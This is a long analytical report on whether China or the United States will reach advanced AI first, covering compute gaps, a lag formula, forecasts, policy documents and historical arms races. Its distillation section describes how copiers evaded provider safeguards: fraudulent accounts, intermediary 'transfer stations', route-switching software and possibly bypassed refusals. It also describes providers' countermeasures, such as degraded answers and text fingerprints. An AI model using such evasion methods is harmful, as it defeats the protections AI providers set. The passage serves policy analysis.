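If Chinese developers get more out of each chip, they could do better than their lag suggests if they had as many chips as the Americans. DeepSeek is the usual example. Epoch AI estimates that its R1 model, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139.3 on the capabilities index. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ and scored 138.7. DeepSeek reached a similar level with about a ninetieth of the compute.

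Part of the saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model on each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. By the rule of six operations per parameter, training it takes less than a tenth of the computation it would take if all the parameters were active. DeepSeek's models work the same way, and the company had too few chips to put off this kind of engineering.

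However, the comparison with Grok 3 is too favourable to DeepSeek. R1 reasons at length before it answers, which raises scores on hard problems, and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI rated does not. A fairer comparison might be OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 in August 2025 with 4.9 × 10²⁴ training operations. By then, American engineers could evidently build such a model with relatively little computing power. DeepSeek had also published R1 and a description of its methods, so rivals with more chips could use them.

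The advantage was still visible in 2026, but smaller. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

Counting DeepSeek's operations may also understate the compute behind R1's abilities. If R1 learned partly from the answers of American models, some of that compute was used in the United States and is not included in the total.

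### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The best training material is the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Without such examples, a developer has to let its model attempt each hard problem repeatedly until it succeeds, and pay for the failed attempts, a cost the copier avoids. Developers also distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, which is an accepted practice.

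The evidence that Chinese companies use distillation on American models comes mainly from American sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes one Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three American security agencies, accused six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

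The published numbers don't fully support that last claim. The agencies report billions of tokens, or word fragments, while a leading model trains on trillions. Distilled answers might be far more useful per word than ordinary text, but they can't have supplied most of these models' knowledge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much the practice matters to Chinese AI as a whole. The accusations also come from a competitor of the accused companies and three security agencies of a rival state. Even so, the companies probably wouldn't have collected 151 million exchanges if distillation didn't help.

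Distillation also cannot copy answers that a model refuses to give. American developers train their models to refuse requests for working cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at them than at programming. The gap fits this explanation, but K3.1 Pro improved a great deal at hacking within three months, so either Moonshot found another way to teach the skill or the refusals were easier to get around than The Decoder supposed.

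Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much harder in September 2026. According to reporting by The Information, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Chinese researchers believe that the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and put a statistical fingerprint in their text. Such a fingerprint is a slight bias in word choice, too faint for a reader to notice, that could later show up in a model trained on that text. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, copiers get around restrictions with a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from, and with software that switches to another route when one is blocked.

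### The nine-month estimate

At the end of November, several outlets reported that China might fall further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in its headline that Chinese models were falling behind "by up to nine months". Nobody had measured a gap that large. According to Parekh, the figure came from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, where researchers put the current gap at three to six months and thought it could reach nine if distillation became impossible.

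This is a guess, but it comes from people who know how much their company depends on answers from American models. It implies that distillation saves them between three and six months, and that without copying they would expect to be nine months behind, which is respectable for companies with so few chips. The American rule of 19 November on rented computing came after the estimate and could widen the gap further. Most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

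So a short lag is weaker evidence about who will be first than it seems. If American progress stopped tomorrow, a Chinese company that relied on distillation would catch up within months and then have to find the next improvement itself. Its record would be little evidence of how quickly it could do so, because a competent copier keeps a steady distance behind the leader whether its own research is brilliant or mediocre.

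There are good reasons to think that Chinese companies could lead one day. Many industries learned to lead by copying. A company that distils copies only another model's answers and still has to train a model of its own, unlike one that steals a finished model's weights. Moonshot managed this with a network of 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer can also improve on copied skills by trial and error, at least on problems where a computer can check the answer. But the evidence that Chinese companies can lead would be a Chinese model that did something important before any American one, and since 2023 every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American.

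### What Chinese developers think

The speakers at the Beijing conference in January were less optimistic about China's prospects than many American headlines. They put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20 percent, and one suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic". Lin blamed a lack of compute, saying that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much and were putting huge amounts of it into research on the next generation of models. Parrack later estimated a much smaller gap of 3.5 to 1 between a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one.

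Chinese executives have some reason to sound modest, because they want chips from their government and no new restrictions from Washington. But Lin's complaint is specific and fits the rest of the evidence. A developer with little spare compute will get the most from ideas that others have already shown to work, and can't risk many failed experiments.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, and pointed to electric cars, where Chinese manufacturers had quickly gone from followers to leaders. But he said that a willingness to take risks and "define the next paradigm" was missing. That willingness matters because whoever builds advanced AI first will have no working example to follow. Chinese companies came to dominate electric cars after others had shown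 that they would sell.

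## Forecasts and scenarios of which state gets there first

The best Chinese developers have a fraction of the compute of their American rivals and match the Americans' models some months later. A short formula relates the compute gap to the delay, and anyone who expects China to reach advanced AI first has to reject at least one of the formula's assumptions.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and that effective compute grows g-fold a year for both. After t years the follower has gᵗ/R times the amount the leader started with. It draws level with that starting point when gᵗ = R, so the lag in years is

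t = ln R / ln g

With a tenfold lead (R = 10) and twelvefold annual growth (g = 12), the lag is 2.30/2.48 years, or about 11 months. With fourfold annual growth (g = 4), it is about 20 months, because the follower takes longer to grow tenfold.

The growth rate g is growth in physical compute multiplied by growth in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Software efficiency is much harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, but it studied the cost of running models, not of training them. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. If compute grows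 fourfold a year, g is 12 with a threefold software gain and 40 with a tenfold gain.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag if R = 3.5 | Lag if R = 7 | Lag if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 11 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 12-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 40-fold | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |

The ratio of 3.5 is Parrack's estimate for one leading developer on each side, and 7 is roughly the ratio between the two countries' stocks. For smaller Chinese companies, the ratio is 10 or worse. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

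The measured lag has averaged seven months, well within the table's range. This mildly supports the formula but doesn't determine g, because a seven-month lag fits a fourfold compute gap with slow software progress about as well as a ninefold gap with fast progress.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any moment. Distillation breaks this assumption in the follower's favour. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. At g = 12, using three times less compute saves the follower about five months, which agrees with the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers thought they would lose without distillation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability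 with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. This estimate favours a follower because it includes gains from everything the follower can copy.

Other algorithms can favour the leader even when a rival adopts them at the same time, because they save more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less for a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiment used tiny models, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds for the most advanced ones.

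The ratio R may not stay constant either. If the leading American developer's compute keeps growing fourfold a year and its Chinese rival's grows threefold, a ratio of 3.5 becomes 8.3 after three years, and the lag at g = 12 rises from six months to ten. The two sides also use their compute differently. Lin Junyang, formerly of Alibaba's Qwen team, complained that serving customers used most of Chinese developers' compute.

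American companies cannot keep growing their compute fourfold a year for long, though. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. If physical compute grew by half each year and software efficiency tripled, a 3.5-fold lead in compute would amount to ten months instead of six. Observers would probably report that China was falling behind, even though the gap in compute had not changed.

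### If AI does the research

Automating AI research could make a compute lead grow, because the developer with more chips could run more automated researchers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) concludes that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". The paper argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation.

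Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies, so its estimate needs checking. At g = 12, a 12-month lead requires 12 times the follower's compute. This is plausible, since a study Anthropic cites forecasts an 11-fold advantage under stricter controls. A 24-month lead requires 144 times the compute, so Anthropic's upper figure holds only if growth slows or American discoveries stay in America.

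AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes algorithmic secrets as hard to keep, since a rival can learn a good deal by talking to a model, reading the papers about it or hiring the people who built it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. DeepSeek's version used perhaps a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for OpenAI's model speculative. Still, even a company that understood a new idea at once would need time to train a model with it, and American companies copy Chinese ideas too.

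Suppose that automation made effective compute grow ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If new ideas spread immediately and the compute ratio stayed at 3.5, the lag would fall from six months, at the old g of 12, to 18 days. But if the leader kept its discoveries secret and automated its research six months before the follower did, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before the follower began. Forecasters who disagree about whether China can keep up often agree about chips but disagree about whether the leader's discoveries would stay secret.

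Whether research would accelerate this much depends on how much progress additional research effort produces. If doubling the effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Below that threshold, the acceleration dies out. The estimates Epoch AI reviews fall on both sides of the threshold. The acceleration also depends on having chips for experiments. In AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold. Compared with a thousandfold increase in researchers, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference.

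There is little direct evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research. METR (2026) finds it credible that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress but cannot tell by how much, partly because most tests of AI research ability lack a human score for comparison. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers are also working on self-improving AI.

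By December, no Chinese model was left in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came twelfth with 47. 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, suggested that recursive self-improvement might explain the American lead.

However, Artificial Analysis had changed the test in late October, adding harder engineering and research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. Its drop seems to reflect the familiar difference between results on public and private tests more than a sudden American acceleration. Impressions of the race also change quickly. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

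### Two scenarios and what has happened since

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument that China could catch up. He thought China would "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He considered China's chipmaking process good enough. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He expected better algorithms to help American companies as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger would, but thought poor security would let China steal them.

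Aschenbrenner was right that China would become a serious competitor. At the time, he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories. His view of chips has held up badly. Chinese factories can make usable AI chips, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei's output in 2026 below 4 percent of Nvidia's, and spare electricity can't make up for that. The largest clusters he described, which would draw 100 gigawatts, are also still far from being built.

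*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, was more pessimistic about China. In it, China remains three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals American algorithms and finished models. According to AI Futures Project, China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute and, starting in 2026, puts two-thirds of that into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, so R is between 1.5 and 2. At g = 12, that gives a lag of two to three months, slightly less than in the scenario.

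China's lag in the scenario has been about right so far. DeepSeek's researchers estimated the actual lag at three to six months in October 2026, although it was up to eight months in the US government's tests. The scenario's assumptions were less accurate. China's share of the world's compute is closer to 10 percent than 15, and there is no public sign of a single national project on the scale imagined, with Moonshot and Alibaba still releasing rival models in late 2026. The roughly correct lag is therefore only weak support for the scenario's reasoning, and its decisive events do not happen until 2027 and 2028.

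### How the follower could arrive first

A Chinese company could make up for having less compute by finding a better algorithm. To offset a 3.5-fold disadvantage, the algorithm would have to be worth about 14 months of the whole field's software progress if software improves threefold a year, or between six and seven months if it improves tenfold. The company would also have to keep the algorithm secret while it trained a model. Epoch AI acknowledges that a shortage of compute encourages developers to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas takes compute, and Google and OpenAI came up with most of the big advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

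Stealing a trained model would be faster than training one, because anyone with the file of its weights, the finished parameters, can run it. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, stored at 8 bits each, would fit on one hard drive. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal an automated researcher and then move faster than the United States by taking less care. Theft of weights remains a plausible danger, but there is no known case of it, since the American accusations of 2026 were about copied answers rather than weights.

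Stealing a model would temporarily eliminate China's lag, but would not give it any more chips. Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. China would then pull ahead only if the leader spent nearly half its time on work that didn't advance its AI, such as safety checks. This is a real possibility, so weak security is more dangerous for a leader that takes more time for safety.

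Pooling looked most promising at the end of 2025. China then had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million. Putting every AI chip into one project would have given China slightly more compute than OpenAI, but it would have meant taking chips from every company using them to serve customers. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, it would reach 6.8 million H100-equivalents. China would have about 3.6 million from its own factories and smuggling, plus whatever it bought legally or rented. This opportunity seems to be closing, at least while Chinese chip production is so limited.

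A Chinese developer could also catch up if it kept working while American developers halted all research for as long as China's current lag. Aschenbrenner thought that the United States might need to slow down for six months at a critical point to make sure its systems were safe, which would use up most or all of its present lead. But a company that delays only its releases and continues its research keeps its lead, and it gives rivals no new model to distil.

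A war over Taiwan would damage the American position most abruptly, by cutting off Nvidia's main source of chips. *AI 2027* has no such war, and a reader of AI Futures Project's explanation objected that "all bets would be off" if China invaded. The United States' existing chips would still give it time. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, a sevenfold lead would last almost three years. China's compute would probably grow more slowly than that while its factories are short of high-bandwidth memory.

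The remaining route is for China to make enough good chips itself, which is unlikely before 2030. In 2018 Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap in rated speed had since narrowed. That trend has reversed, and Epoch AI now expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

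Forecasts for the years after 2030 are much less certain. AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, in a reply to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines and the United States might run short of electricity.

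Chinese factories would begin to matter too late if advanced AI comes first. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If this is roughly right, there is about an even chance that nobody will have reached advanced AI by the time Chinese factories begin to matter. The most credible way for China to get there first is for AI to take longer than most people in the American industry expect, because this requires neither a blunder by the United States nor a discovery that nobody can copy.

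### Putting a probability on it

Few forecasters have directly estimated which state will reach advanced AI first. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters give Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6 percent chance, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent. The remaining 26 percent covers everyone else, including other American companies, so China's share is evidently smaller than that. Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) puts the chance at 25 percent, but only 17 people took part, and the largest model in 2035 might not be the best or belong to the country that reached advanced AI first.

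Speakers at the Beijing conference in January 2026 put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20 percent. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* expresses 70 percent confidence that the United States is "much more likely" to build transformative AI first, at least if it comes within 5 to 15 years. A commenter pointed out that this isn't a 70 percent probability that the United States will win. Someone could hold the same view and give China a 5 percent chance or a 30 percent chance.

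Based on these estimates, the chance seems to be between a tenth and a quarter, but only a few people gave them, and they were answering different questions, so it would be a mistake to average the numbers.

Forecasts about rankings are easier to score, but the scoring can still go wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required the result to cover broad ability and stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In July 2026 Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for building web pages. The State of AI Report graded its prediction a hit while admitting that this was not an overall lead, which made it a miss by the report's own standard.

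An older forecast did worse. On 30 November 2017, TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) reported on a new study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TNW, the American lead would last another five years and then vanish, but the lead was growing by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years to the day after the article, and no Chinese model passed its successor, GPT-4, until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That is the longest lag Epoch AI has measured.

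The five-year figure is TNW's paraphrase, and Elsa Kania's study was partly about the Chinese armed forces, so she may have meant something other than frontier models. American chip controls don't explain why the forecast was wrong, because they began less than two months before the five years were up. A reader in 2017 could see how fast China was increasing its efforts in AI, but not that the next big advance would come from training language models on a scale that only a few American companies were willing to pay for.

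### Whether being first matters

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that a lead of months might be if progress were fast enough. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks billions of automated scientists could compress decades of weapons research into a few years and even find a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them.

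*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, asks what the winner would do next. If the United States reached advanced AI a year before China, China would know that it could be done and have every reason to hurry. Gwern lists some options for the United States: sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. Few advocates of racing say which they favour. Gwern also rejects the answer that the AI will think of something, because the government might be unwilling to carry out any workable plan the AI proposes.

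This is a good objection to racing without a plan, but it doesn't prove that a lead would be useless. A state might use its advantage without attacking, for example to find and repair weaknesses in its own computer networks or to bargain from a stronger position. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the leader should use part of its lead to work on safety and the rest to enforce rules on other countries, but a lead of three to eight months is probably too short for both.

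Ding objects that inventing a technology matters less than using it widely. He points out that the United States overtook Britain because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every industry, even though it did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals between 1870 and 1914. By this standard he found China weak. He reports that it ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States, and that in 2018 its companies used cloud computing less than half as much as American ones.

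Much of that evidence predates modern language models, and China may have improved. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes newer research that reported impressive use of AI in the physical world by Chinese companies. JPMorganChase thinks China is betting mainly on adoption and the US on frontier capability. Even Anthropic, which considers model capability the most important part of the competition, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

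Ding's history is a good guide if AI spreads as electricity did, with rivals able to buy or copy each invention long before it changes the economy, but it would be a poor one if the first country to automate research kept its discoveries and went on accelerating. A contest over adoption doesn't automatically favour China either, because using AI widely takes chips to run the models. For running finished models, the United States has its full national advantage in chips, about 7 to 1.

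## Official documents and past races: is there a race, and who is running it?

Most forecasts of which state will reach advanced AI first assume that both the United States and China are trying to. American leaders say they are in a race. Chinese leaders talk mainly about using AI in factories, hospitals and schools, and specialists disagree about how far to believe them.

### What China has said it wants

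In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Four months later, China passed the United States in number of supercomputers. Americans have cited the plan ever since as proof that China intends to dominate AI. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
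|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 20 percent a year in the 2020s, which is fast but not unusual for a young industry. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, compares the 2030 target with a commercial forecast for the same year. The target was about a fifth above the forecast for China's AI market and below the one for America's, so Lovely concluded that China was planning ordinary industrial growth. The target and the forecast may cover different products, but his conclusion seems right for 2017. A government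 that expected machines to take over most intellectual work by 2030 would probably have set a less conventional goal than a trillion-yuan industry.

The State Council did ask for research into systems that would combine people and machines, and whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But this was one item in a long programme that also covered swarms, virtual reality and quantum computing. Language processing came last in a list of eight key technologies, although Google's researchers had published the Transformer a month earlier. The planners evidently did not foresee that language models would lead the field.

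Later documents are harder to interpret, partly because of translation. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this as either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual American name for advanced AI, or "general-purpose AI", which could mean any chatbot. An English reader's view of Chinese intentions can depend on which translation they read.

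The plans with detailed targets are clearer. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. He described robots and other physical uses of AI as a major priority in China's latest Five-Year Plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

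Chan also thinks China has something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. If the Chinese state is racing, the strongest evidence is for a race in semiconductors.

### What American officials have said

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard Snell's testimony on supercomputers in 2017, officially advised Congress on the AGI race in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American military procurement,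 which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others.

The proposal was ambitious but lacked detail. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and, in the same sentence, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely pointed out that these are different goals. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission offered no specific investment strategy.

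One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for evidence and found AGI mentioned only in the sections recommending that the United States build it. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a better argument in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and the United States needed to be the first mover. That would be a reason to hurry even if China had no crash programme, though it doesn't show that a Manhattan Project is the best way to get there first.

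The Commission has since moved on to other subjects, calling in 2025 for a big national effort on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its March 2026 paper, *Two Loops*, still describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI, but, much as Chan does, it describes a Chinese strategy of using cheap open models throughout the country's factories, logistics networks and robots.

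The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which the Commission released on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI, from chips to trained models. According to Radio Free Asia's (2026) summary of the 30 recommendations, the Commission wants independent security checks before Chinese open-weight models are used in critical infrastructure. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

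The White House's language became more ambitious over the same two years. Its *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, opens by claiming that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The same passage, as quoted in Asia Times, compares this to the space race. According to the plan, the benefits will go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem". Unlike the first moon landing, a lead of that kind can change hands every few years.

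In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". A few days later, International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) reported that he would put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new body to maintain American dominance. On 20 November, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan (2026), Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that whoever wins this race wins everything.

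Chinese commentators see much of this as American exaggeration. When the Commission warned in August 2026 that China's use of data could give it an advantage in AI, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) called the Commission hawkish and accused it of hype. It quoted Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, who said that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Kuiken had led a delegation to China the month before, the Commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he asked for. Simon thought Beijing saw little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to people who kept recommending restrictions. That reluctance is understandable, but it leaves Americans with less evidence of what China intends.

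### Is China racing?

Lovely argues that the people who say China is racing for AGI have shown no evidence, and that the United States is the only superpower with a government commission publicly demanding a race to superintelligence. He does not claim to know that China isn't racing.

The spending figures support his view. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, or about 18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend 650 billion in 2026. That is about 2 percent of American GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. Some of the money will go to buildings abroad and ordinary cloud services, but American companies are plainly sprinting already, without the programme the Commission asked for.

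Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which would be odd for a state to allow if it wanted a decisive lead in secret. In its joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee called open-weight releases a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It cited Huawei and ZTE as a precedent, because their cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. If the committee is right, China is competing hard for customers rather than for a secret, decisive lead.

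The best counterargument is that official wording is a poor guide to what companies will build. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company was aiming for AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk this way, but he thinks most of China's AI industry has other priorities.

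Chinese founders have reason to exaggerate their ambitions, since talk of AGI attracts researchers and investors. But their companies' models are only months behind the American ones, and a company approaches AGI by improving its general models, whatever the ministries call that work. The absence of AGI from Chinese government plans doesn't prove that China isn't racing. American government plans didn't mention AGI for most of the past decade either, though OpenAI was founded to build it.

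The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party bases its case more on China's conduct than on its plans. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority", and also says that Beijing wants control of everything from chips to applications. Chan would agree that Beijing wants control of chips. The export controls are the clearest case of American policy speeding up a race, but they didn't start it. China had already set out in 2014 to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

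Companies are racing each other, and the American government has declared itself part of the race. The Chinese government is pushing hard for its own chips and for wide use of AI, but nobody has published good evidence that it has a crash programme for AGI. It could have a secret one, but rival Chinese companies still have enough chips to release competitive models. China could still reach AGI first even if its government hasn't set out to.

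### The German bomb

Americans have misjudged rivals' programmes before. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield warns people who work on AI safety that they might one day support a sprint against a Chinese project that doesn't exist. His main examples of such mistakes are the atomic bomb and the "missile gap".

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938, and many physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to support research on the chain reaction. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941.

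The following June, Germany decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb, so the United States had no competitor for most of the Manhattan Project. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, and Germany's physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

In November 1944, Allied investigators captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany had no atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left once he learned there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The others carried on, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either.

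Belfield thinks the fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is speculative, because the United States might have wanted the bomb anyway, for the war against Japan or later for the Cold War. His point about the Soviet Union is stronger. Germany was not really in the race, but Soviet spies took so much from the Manhattan Project that their country tested its own bomb only four years after the United States did.

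In the comments on Belfield's essay, one reader objected that the scientists had made the right decision given what they knew, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield agreed. He had already written that they were arguably right at the time, and he wouldn't fault anyone for starting in 1939. He was troubled that the correct information arrived in 1944 and changed almost nothing.

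### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, six weeks later. American intelligence had no good way of counting Soviet missiles, so analysts estimated how many the Soviet Union could build. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959. With that many, the Soviets might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

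Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union turned out to have four missiles in 1961, when the United States had about forty. A declassified American estimate from that September allowed for between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. On either figure, the United States was ahead. The government had learned this from satellite photographs, and the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public in a speech that October.

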